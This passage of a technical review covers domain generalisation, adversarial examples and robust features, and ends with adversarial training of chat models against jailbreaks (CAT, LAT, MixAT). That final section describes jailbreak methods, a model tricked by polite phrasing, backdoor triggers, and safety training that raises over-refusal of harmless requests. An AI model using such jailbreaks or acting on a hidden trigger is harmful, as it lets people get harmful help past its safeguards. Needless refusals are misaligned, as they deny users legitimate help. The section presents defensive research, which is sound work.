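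A more recent comparison also suggests that the network matters more than the method. Lin, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Class-Invariant Test-Time Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, compared six methods using one fixed training recipe. With a ResNet-18, the best specialised method beat standard training by 1.4 points on PACS and 0.4 on Office-Home. Switching to a ResNet-50 raised the accuracy of standard training by 4.8 points on PACS and about 6.5 on Office-Home. They did not tune the recipe for each method or report error bars, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

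### Better benchmarks and later methods

Piratla argues that benchmarks like PACS are unreasonable. The differences between photographs, paintings and cartoons may reveal little about how sketches differ from all three, just as training on rotated images need not prepare a network for blurred ones. In Piratla's view, such benchmarks may have made the field look more stagnant than it is. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had similar doubts, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could easily collect some. They suggested using medical images from different hospitals or driving scenes from different cities.

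*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled datasets of this more realistic kind. In one, the task is to detect disease in images of stained tissue, whose colour and scale can vary between hospitals. WILDS also supplies validation data from outside the training domains, so developers can choose settings on unfamiliar data without using the test domain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses this validation data to select models for two WILDS datasets and reports state-of-the-art results in medical imaging.

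Other researchers have reported gains on DomainBed's own datasets. In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025), a new method raised accuracy from standard training's 77.3% to 80.0% on VLCS, from 44.0% to 47.5% on DomainNet, and from 47.8% to 53.7% on Terra Incognita. These gains are well above the one-point margin in the original DomainBed study, but the best earlier method had already achieved most of the improvement, and the new method beat it by only 0.4 to 0.8 points.

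Reported gains can also shrink when someone reruns both methods. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists a published accuracy of 56.4% on Terra Incognita for IB-ERM, a variant of standard training, and a benchmark result of 46.1% for standard training. In the paper's reruns, IB-ERM scored 50.3% and standard training 49.0%, so the gap fell from 10.3 points to 1.3. Copying baselines from earlier papers, as *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) does, is still common and can make differences between experimental set-ups look like differences between methods.

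Standard training is also hard to beat outside image recognition. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* compares training objectives using validation data from the training domains only. No objective was significantly better than standard training in either of two kinds of test, and several were significantly worse in one of them. ERM++ came closest in that test, with an average gain of 0.8 points that was not statistically significant.

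### CrossGrad in later comparisons

Piratla and colleagues compared CrossGrad with their later method, common-specific decomposition (CSD). CSD gives each training domain its own final layer, which is the sum of a part common to all domains and a small domain-specific part. A penalty keeps the two parts perpendicular so the common part does not include what is specific to one domain. At test time, the network uses only the common part.

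The table shows each method's gain or loss against standard training, in percentage points. The CrossGrad column comes from the same repeated runs as in Piratla's thesis:

| Training data | CrossGrad | CSD |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari, 25 writers | +0.8 | +3.1 |
| Devanagari, 50 writers | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| Devanagari, 76 writers | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| Nepali, 27 writers | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| Speech, 50 speakers | +0.7 | +1.1 |
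| Speech, 100 speakers | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| Speech, 200 speakers | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Speech, 1,000 speakers | +0.4 | +0.5 |

CSD did better than CrossGrad in all eight comparisons, with much less computation. The researchers chose every method's settings fairly, using writers and speakers absent from both the training and test data. Two of the researchers had helped develop CrossGrad, so the test was not independent, though they had more reason to favour CSD.

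In another experiment, models trained on digits rotated by 15 to 75 degrees were tested on rotations of 0 and 90 degrees. Ordinary augmentation with flips and crops raised the accuracy of standard training from 89.0% to 93.6%. Adding CSD raised it to 94.7%, a further gain about a quarter as large. The experiment did not include CrossGrad.

Zhou and colleagues, who had not worked on CrossGrad, tested it for their DDAIG paper. It beat standard training on all four digit datasets, with the largest gain (3.6 points) on SVHN's house numbers. On PACS, the only clear gain was 2.8 points on paintings. Accuracy on photographs did not change, and the gains of about a point on cartoons and sketches were close to the margin of error. On Office-Home, CrossGrad was 0.4 to 0.5 points worse than standard training on three domains and matched it on the fourth.

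Another test was recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras, with each camera as a domain. When the model was trained on one dataset and tested on another, CrossGrad left the share of correct first matches unchanged at 48.5%. With the datasets swapped, the share fell from 57.7% to 56.7%.

The selection is less clearly fair here. Zhou and colleagues seem to have picked λ for DDAIG separately for each test domain on the digits. If they picked CrossGrad's step size the same way, some of CrossGrad's gain over standard training, which has no such setting, could be an artefact of that selection. Sicilia and colleagues took CrossGrad's scores from the DDAIG paper, so their table adds no new evidence.

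Two papers tested CrossGrad with very few labels. In *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2021), CrossGrad scored 0.6 points below standard training with ten labelled images per class in each PACS training domain, and 0.7 points above it with five. In *Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization with Stochastic StyleMatch* (2021), CrossGrad was within 0.1 points of standard training on Office-Home with either number of labels, while DDAIG was 0.5 to 1.2 points worse. Using all the labels raised the accuracy of standard training from 57.1% to 64.7%.

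In these tests, CrossGrad improved results on digits, on paintings and with few speakers, but had little or no benefit on Office-Home. There seems to be no published rerun from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how CrossGrad would perform with current networks and against a baseline tuned equally carefully.

### Pretrained models and unseen domains

In most of these image tests, the network starts from pretrained weights. Zhou and colleagues used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which consists mainly of photographs, for their PACS experiments. The network had already learned from many photographs, even when they left the PACS photographs out of training. Standard training and CrossGrad both scored 96.0% on the photograph domain, far above their results on the other three.

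Larger pretrained models leave little room for improvement on PACS. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trains only a linear classifier on the features of existing models. With a large version of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, average accuracy was 98.6%, and accuracy on the worst domain was 95.4%. Giving the classifier information about the domain left the average unchanged. With a small version of DINOv2, another pretrained model, the same information raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0%. The experiment did not perturb images, but it suggests that methods built on domain labels help less when the pretrained features are already good.

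Research on segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image, has moved in the same direction. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews more than 40 methods for training on simulated scenes and testing on real ones. Older methods try to learn general features from varied training images, while newer ones try to preserve what a large pretrained model has learned. All the newer methods in the review change the model's features rather than its input images.

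Augmentation can still help when it matches the expected change. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 23.1% to 32.5% by using a much larger range of styles for the training images, and to 33.8% with further changes to the method. In *Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026), several kinds of style augmentation improved the average precision for aerial and satellite scenes by 2.5 to 4.5 points, from a baseline of 66.5%. Training on the target domain itself gave 95.4%, so most of the gap remained.

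Web-trained models may score well on a test domain because they have already seen it in pretraining. The web contains many sketches and cartoons, and these remain in the pretraining data even when they are left out of the final training stage. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) separates part of LAION, a very large collection of web images, into natural images and renditions such as drawings. When CLIP was trained on only one kind, its ability to generalise fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet. Ordinary CLIP models therefore seem to do much better largely because they have seen both kinds.

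Schwonberg and Gottschalk raise a similar objection to methods that use real photographs while claiming to generalise from simulated scenes to real ones. They accept that this is practical but say it avoids the actual problem. A developer who only needs to recognise sketches can use a model that has already learned from them. But a high score on sketches is weak evidence that a model will work on images from a new hospital scanner. That test should use scans that could not have been in the pretraining data, such as unpublished ones.

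## What the network learns from each kind of perturbation

Changing part of an input while keeping its label makes that part a less reliable guide to the label, so training reduces the network's reliance on it. In the earlier example with letter shape and slant, weakening the slant made the next update favour shape. The network comes to rely more on other features that predict the label in the training data, and some of these may be no better than the ones it relied on before.

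The effect can also be narrow. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs, half of them overlaid with faint geometric patterns. The networks then coped better with patterns of a different structure, but not with patterns in new colours.

### Robust and non-robust features

Adversarial training changes whatever the label loss is most sensitive to. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, this is often a real pattern in the data that people cannot see. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

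average of y·f(x) > 0,

and robustly useful if this still holds under the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

average of [ min over δ in S of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose an attacker can lower y·f(x) by 0.5 on every image. A feature whose average y·f(x) is 0.8 falls to 0.3 and still helps. One that averages 0.3 is useful but non-robust, because it falls to −0.2 and then points to the wrong label on average. Standard training favors the first kind only because it correlates more strongly with the label.

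To find out whether real images contain both kinds, Ilyas and colleagues built a "robust dataset" from CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image with 1,000 gradient steps, so that the network's last hidden layer gives nearly the same values as it does for x.
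4. Give the result the label of x.

The new image has the features that the robust network uses to recognise x. Its other features come from the random starting image, so they should not help to predict the label. Repeating the procedure with a network that had standard training gave a "non-robust dataset" for comparison. The researchers then trained new networks and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images:

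| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ2 limit 0.25 | PGD, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust dataset, without any attacks, produced a partly robust network. Robustness therefore depends on the choice of data as well as the training method.

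A second experiment tested whether a network can learn to classify images from non-robust features alone. The researchers perturbed each image, within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, until a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then used that label for training. To a person, the new training set looks completely mislabelled. When they chose the wrong labels at random, a new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly.

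When every class received the label of the next class in the list, accuracy was 43.7%. The visible features of those training images all matched the original class, so a network that relied on them would mislabel nearly every test image. The invisible perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the assigned class.

### Features, bugs or both

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments, with no failed attempts. Two who repeated the work had been sceptical at first. The disagreement was about how to interpret the results.

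Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objects that in the experiment with random labels, at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy came from robust features that the attack had slightly changed. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain how this can happen. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. Perturbing images towards "cat" gives values of 1.1 and −0.9, and perturbing them towards "dog" gives 0.9 and −1.1. The images labelled "cat" now average 0.1 and those labelled "dog" average −0.1, so a network could learn the right rule from this small difference. This leakage cannot explain the experiment with shifted labels, where the robust features strongly indicate the wrong class, and Goh found no evidence of it there.

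Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. A new network trained on them did not learn to classify real images, so these examples exploited quirks of a single network. The original researchers accepted this and said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the quirks would not remove the ones that do.

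Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the invisible patterns should count as features at all. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust datasets with labels and also with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned. The table gives accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, as a share of what the same method achieves with ordinary images:

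| Learning method | Robust dataset | Non-robust dataset |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 88% | 65% |
| Diffusion model, which learns to remove noise | 86% | 14% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning. This limits how much the features reveal about the images, but attackers can still exploit them because classifiers trained with labels depend on them.

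In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues proposed a way to tell the two kinds of adversarial example apart. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random weights and average their predictions. They then measure how far the average prediction moves between the original image and the adversarial example, and divide by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the other networks also classify the image as a different object, so the attack has changed a feature the networks share. A value near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network.

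Many of the adversarial examples that fooled a network with standard training at small ε were bugs, while most at larger ε changed features. Adversarial training made both kinds harder to produce. On CIFAR-10, attacks needed an ε of about 32/255 to change the features of an adversarially trained network enough. Adversarial training therefore removes weak spots peculiar to the network as well as turning it away from non-robust features.

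The bugs, which were designed not to transfer, were also fragile. After random crops, small rotations and colour changes, only 4% of them kept their wrong label, compared with 95% of ordinary PGD examples. Another 86% returned to the correct label.

Crawford and colleagues also found that the robust dataset still contains non-robust features. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which allows much larger perturbations than the original tests did, standard training on that dataset gave 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Li and colleagues also found little robustness under AutoAttack. A network trained on the robust dataset therefore acquires only a small part of what the adversarially trained network has learned.

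### Gradients that people can interpret

Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people than those of standard networks. Ilyas and colleagues explained this with a model of two classes whose features follow normal distributions.

Suppose the first feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second predicts the class better because its averages are two standard deviations from zero, but a change of 0.4 moves it from one class's average to the other's. The most accurate linear classifier divides each average by the feature's variance, which gives the weights (1, 20). The classifier's input gradient points almost entirely along the second feature, at an angle of 76° to the line joining the two class averages.

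Training against an ℓ2 attack has the same effect as increasing each feature's variance σ² to

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ gets smaller as the attack gets stronger. With λ = 10, the first variance rises only from 1 to 1.19, but the second rises from 0.01 to 0.137. The weights become (0.84, 1.46), and the angle shrinks to 49°. Following the gradient now changes the input more as a real change of class would. The theorem covers only this simple model, but it suggests why the gradient of a robust image classifier might highlight parts of the object instead of what looks like noise.

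Style transfer, which uses a network's hidden layers to repaint a photograph in the style of another picture, gives some practical support. In one of the Distill comments, it worked with an adversarially trained ResNet but not with an ordinary one. Final robust accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because style transfer also works with VGG, an older network that is hardly more robust than an ordinary ResNet. In their response, Ilyas and colleagues found that VGG's first few layers are nearly as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet.

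### Shape, texture and transfer

A natural reading of these results is that adversarial training teaches networks to rely on an object's shape instead of its texture. Fine texture consists of small differences between neighbouring pixels, which a small perturbation can overwrite, while an outline is harder to erase. But ignoring texture is not enough to make a network robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) lists a ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs, whose textures no longer match the object, along with one trained against ℓ2 attacks:

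| Training | ImageNet | Corrupted images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised photographs | 60.2% | 39.4% | 19.3% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 57.9% | 31.8% | 56.3% |

The network trained on stylised photographs did better on images with noise, blur and similar damage, but much worse under attack.

Robust features also help in learning new tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compares robust and standard networks, both pretrained on ImageNet, as starting points for 12 classification tasks and for detecting and outlining objects. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the standard ones, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. The features that adversarial training discards may therefore be more useful for the ImageNet test than for recognising things in general, which would fit the results of Li and colleagues.

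#### Separate statistics in AdvProp

AdvProp, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses adversarial images to raise accuracy on clean ones. It addresses a problem with batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel by the batch's mean and standard deviation. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. These statistics suit neither group, so a typical clean value of 0 becomes −0.71.

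AdvProp gives adversarial images their own normalisation layers but uses the same weights for clean and adversarial images everywhere else. This lets the shared weights learn from the adversarial images without mixed statistics distorting the normalisation of clean images. At test time the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, describe AdvProp as improving accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. They reached similar accuracy on corrupted images using ordinary adversarial training with a small ε, so AdvProp's separate layers may matter mainly for clean accuracy.

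### Noise and blur, fog and contrast

Robust features would be most valuable if they also helped with changes that weren't designed to fool the network. A common test of this is CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that adversarial training helped with blur but significantly reduced accuracy under severe fog and contrast changes. At the most severe level of contrast change, accuracy was 85.7% with standard training and 55.3% with adversarial training.

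Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain this pattern in terms of frequency. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as a sky that gets lighter towards the horizon. High frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. Random noise has far more high-frequency content than natural images do, while blur removes mostly high frequencies. Fog and changes in contrast affect mainly low frequencies.

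To test the explanation, they added single waves of equal ℓ2 norm to the images. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the very lowest. When they added only very low-frequency noise, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. This fits the rule about perturbations and reliance. Attacks on a standard network consist mostly of high frequencies, so adversarial training makes the network depend more on low frequencies, which fog damages.

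However, low frequencies are not the same as shape. Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on images filtered so heavily that they looked like blobs of colour, and it was still right more than 30% of the time.

The rule also has an exception. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, although under the rule it should have risen. Matching the frequencies of a change is evidently not enough if the patterns differ.

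#### A smaller ε

Kireev and colleagues argued that earlier studies had used networks trained with too large an ε. On CIFAR-10-C, standard training gave about 74.6% accuracy and adversarial training with the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%, but training with 1/255 gave 82.7%. A large ε costs so much clean accuracy that accuracy on damaged images falls too. They then searched for the best ε for each norm and dataset, including ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes:

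| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

The gain is large on CIFAR-10 but less than a point on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 training raised average accuracy on noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as compression, but accuracy on fog and contrast still fell. A smaller ε therefore reduces but does not remove the problem Yin and colleagues described.

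Much of the benefit may not depend on the gradient. When Kireev and colleagues added random noise to half of the training images, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 85.0%, higher than with either kind of adversarial training. Adding noise to every image gave only 80.5%, because the network adapted to one noise level and had a higher loss on cleaner images. Adversarial training avoided this problem because it requires a low loss everywhere within the limit. The comparison slightly favours noise training, because the test also includes noise among its corruptions.

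### Natural changes and backgrounds

Better results on artificially damaged images do not always carry over to photographs from a new source, as Kireev and colleagues note in summarising *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. In that paper's test on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs, a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255 scored 1.35 points higher than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. But its ImageNet accuracy was only 47.9%, so a developer would gain little from the extra 1.35 points.

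Croce and colleagues tested RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10-C, on a new set of test images and on images from another source. Models with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on all three. They also attacked these images with AutoAttack and found that models that were robust on CIFAR-10 tended to be robust on them too. Unlike most of the studies discussed so far, these tests measure the same networks on both attacks and new data. But they do not isolate the effect of robustness, because the more robust models often had higher clean accuracy as well.

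The same study found that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were worse than standard ones at recognising that an image came from an unfamiliar dataset. This would make it harder for a developer to detect a change of domain.

#### Why a robust network may look at the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make a network more dependent on backgrounds. They start with a linear model that predicts a number from core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only accompany them in the training data. For an attack limited to ε in the ℓp norm, they proved that the worst-case squared error equals

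(1 − c²)·σ² + (c·σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where σ² is the clean squared error, c = √(2/π), or about 0.80, and θ stands for the weights. The norm q depends on the attack. It is ℓ∞ for an ℓ1 attack, ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attack and ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack.

Suppose that a background feature always has the same value as the core feature in training. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then make identical predictions on clean data, but the attacker's damage depends on their norm:

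| Attack | Norm of (1, 0) | Norm of (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 |

A model that uses the background as well as the object is more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features fully, so using the background normally gives no advantage unless it varies on a larger scale than the object. If the background's values are three times as large, a weight of 0.167 has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 had before, and the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which determines how much an ℓ∞ attack can change the output, falls to 0.67. In a new domain where the background no longer matches the object, the model that uses the background makes larger errors.

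Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five image benchmarks, some with artificially changed backgrounds and one with household objects photographed from unusual angles. These networks relied on backgrounds more than standard ones did, and the effect was stronger with ℓ2 training, as the theory predicts. The researchers also found that a misleading feature in the training data can raise robust accuracy if the test data still contains it. High robust accuracy may therefore come partly from cues that a new domain lacks.

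A background can also be informative. In 2026, Luo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class. Accuracy dropped sharply for some classes but hardly changed or rose for others. They also found that inverse adversarial training, which guides training with images perturbed to lower the loss, shifted the network's attention to the background more than ordinary adversarial training did. Their method estimates whether each image's background helps or misleads the network and corrects the network's scores accordingly.

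### What CrossGrad's plots measure

The same rule predicts that CrossGrad's label classifier will rely less on whatever identifies the domain. Shankar and colleagues support this with plots of g, the domain network's estimate of an image's domain features. In these plots, which cover only rotated MNIST, perturbed digits moved towards neighbouring rotation angles and images did not cluster by digit.

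This evidence is weaker than it looks because the plots describe only the domain network. CrossGrad's purpose is to change the label classifier, and no plot shows that classifier's features. Information about the digit could also remain in directions of g that a two-dimensional plot leaves out.

A more serious problem is that the domain network computes both the perturbation and g. Its gradient is the direction that most changes its own prediction, so g would change even if the image did not look rotated. A pattern that people cannot see can change an ordinary classifier's answer, and probably a domain classifier's too. The label classifier would then learn to ignore faint noise associated with a font while still relying on the font's slant. This would fit Zhou and colleagues' objection that CrossGrad's perturbations look like fine noise.

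The most direct evidence about the label classifier comes from the simulation in Piratla's thesis. CrossGrad brought the weights closer to the ideal ones, but the model had only a few features. Shankar and colleagues did not measure CrossGrad's sensitivity to different frequencies, its reliance on backgrounds or its accuracy under attack, and the RobustBench comparison included no networks trained with domain gradients. Neither study can therefore show whether domain-guided training makes a network easier or harder to attack.

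The method of Crawford and colleagues suggests a way to check CrossGrad's perturbations. A developer could train several domain classifiers from different random weights, use one of them to perturb the images, and test the others on the results. If the others also predict a different font, the perturbation has changed a feature that the classifiers share. People would still have to look at the images to judge whether that feature is slant or invisible noise.

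## Perturbing embeddings and activations in language models

Text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A gradient step can brighten a pixel by 1%, but an attacker changing text has to add, remove or replace whole tokens. With a list of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to choose 20 tokens to add to a prompt.

A language model's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a row of numbers learned in training. The later layers receive only these numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to them. Adversarial training can therefore perturb the embeddings the way it perturbs the pixels of an image. It can also perturb activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next.

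### Movie reviews in 2016

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used this approach to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. They concatenated all the embeddings in a review into one vector and perturbed it with a single step along the gradient of the label loss, limiting the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation to ε for the whole review.

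During adversarial training, a network could learn larger embeddings and correspondingly smaller weights in the next layer, which would weaken a perturbation of length ε without changing the output for unperturbed text. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both weighted by word frequency. The embeddings of an average review, with 239 words and 256 numbers per word, then form a vector of length about 247, so a perturbation with a typical ε of 5 changes it by about 2%.

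On the IMDB reviews, adversarial training lowered the test error from 7.39% to 6.21%, or 295 fewer mistakes in 25,000 reviews. Random perturbations of the labelled reviews lowered it only to 7.20%. Virtual adversarial training, which also used unlabelled reviews, reached 5.91%. In the embeddings, "bad" had been the third-closest word to "good", presumably because the two words appear in similar sentences, but after adversarial training it was the nineteenth.

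These are error rates on ordinary reviews. Miyato and colleagues said their method was not a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no real word and an attacker presumably cannot change the embeddings directly.

### Continuous adversarial training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Some attacks search automatically for text to add to the request, while others use a second language model to reword the request until the chat model answers it.

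In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, which trains a model on prompts found by such a search. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the search with gradient steps on the embeddings. In their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful reply h and a safe refusal s. Ten gradient steps look for the perturbation δ that makes h most likely, moving each token's embedding by at most ε. The weight update then minimises the sum of two parts:

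- safety: −log p(s | x + δ) + log p(h | x + δ)
- usefulness: −log p(a | u), where u is an ordinary request and a is a helpful answer to it.

The safety part makes the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. Without the usefulness part, the model could minimise its loss by refusing everything, much as small MNIST networks under PGD training gave every image the same answer. The term log p(h | x + δ) also has no lower limit, so training could keep lowering it even if everything else got worse. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore greatly reduced the effect of each safety term once it had passed a set value.

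R2D2 used 2,570 forward and backward passes to produce one adversarial example, while CAT used 20. A complete training run with R2D2 used 299 times as many passes as one with CAPO, a variant of CAT. CAPO needs no ordinary requests because it compares the model's answers with those of the original model.

CAT also seemed to protect against attacks on the text itself. The rewording attack succeeded on 40% of harmful requests against a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and 10% against one trained with CAT. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO without perturbations, robustness did not improve, so the extra refusal examples alone did not produce the gain. The rewording attack still often succeeded against two other models trained with CAT, Phi-3-mini and Mistral.

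They also found that the model trained with R2D2 had partly learned to react to the form of a request. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the request began with "Could you please". It also answered harmful requests phrased this way.

#### Why embedding changes might protect against text changes

The transfer from embeddings to text is surprising because the perturbations are small. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average embedding length. Two perpendicular embeddings of average length are 1.41 times that length apart, so a perturbation this small would not normally turn one token into another.

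Across several Gemma models, the loss under embedding attacks correlated almost perfectly with the loss under text attacks (r = 0.99). But the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, gave the first theoretical explanation. They studied a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, and proved an upper limit on its error when an attacker changes some of those examples. The limit falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. It also depends on how strongly the embedding matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Fu and Wang added a penalty that makes this stretching more even, and reported a better balance between robustness and usefulness on six real models. The theorem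 covers only the simplified model, whose task doesn't involve harmful requests.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations deeper in the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues expected this to work better because later layers represent more abstract features (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024). An earlier version of LAT chose perturbations that made the desired answer less likely. Their targeted version, like CAT, chooses perturbations that make a particular harmful answer more likely.

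The perturbations apply to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and only at the prompt's token positions. The weight update again has a safety part and a part that preserves ordinary behaviour. For Llama-3-8B, the second part penalised differences between the new model's predictions and the original's on harmless conversations.

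The table compares the original Llama-3-8B with ordinary refusal training and with refusal training that perturbs both embeddings and activations. The first four rows give the share of harmful requests that succeeded:

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests reworded by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
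| Requests with optimised extra text | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Replies that the attacker begins | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The perturbations lowered each attack's success rate or left it at zero, and reduced the MMLU score by about 2.5 points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true success rates may be lower. On Llama-2, their method used over 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2.

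They also used LAT against backdoors, in which a hidden trigger phrase makes a model behave harmfully. For one backdoor, ordinary preference training raised the average safety score with the trigger present from −12.9 to −8.7, while adding LAT raised it to 2.7. Neither method used the trigger phrase in training. With LAT, the developer does not need to find the phrase, because a perturbation can produce the harmful behaviour directly.

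Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT would remove the parts of a network responsible for harmful behaviour, but their tests on removing dangerous knowledge suggest that much of that knowledge remains. With LAT, repeated training on two examples recovered 59.9% of the lost performance on average, compared with 74.7% without it.

### Later tests and successors

The 2024 results became less impressive when other researchers combined several attacks. *MixAT* (2025) counts a harmful request as successful if at least one attack works, much as AutoAttack does for images. These are its results for Llama-3-8B, where XSTest is a set of harmless requests that look risky and MT-Bench measures the quality of answers:

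| Training | At least one attack works | XSTest requests answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 98.0% | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% | 58.0% | 65.7% |
| LAT, published model | 40.0% | 63.6% | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| LAT, retrained | 67.5% | 84.4% | 55.9% | 72.2% |
| MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% | 59.1% | 55.6% |

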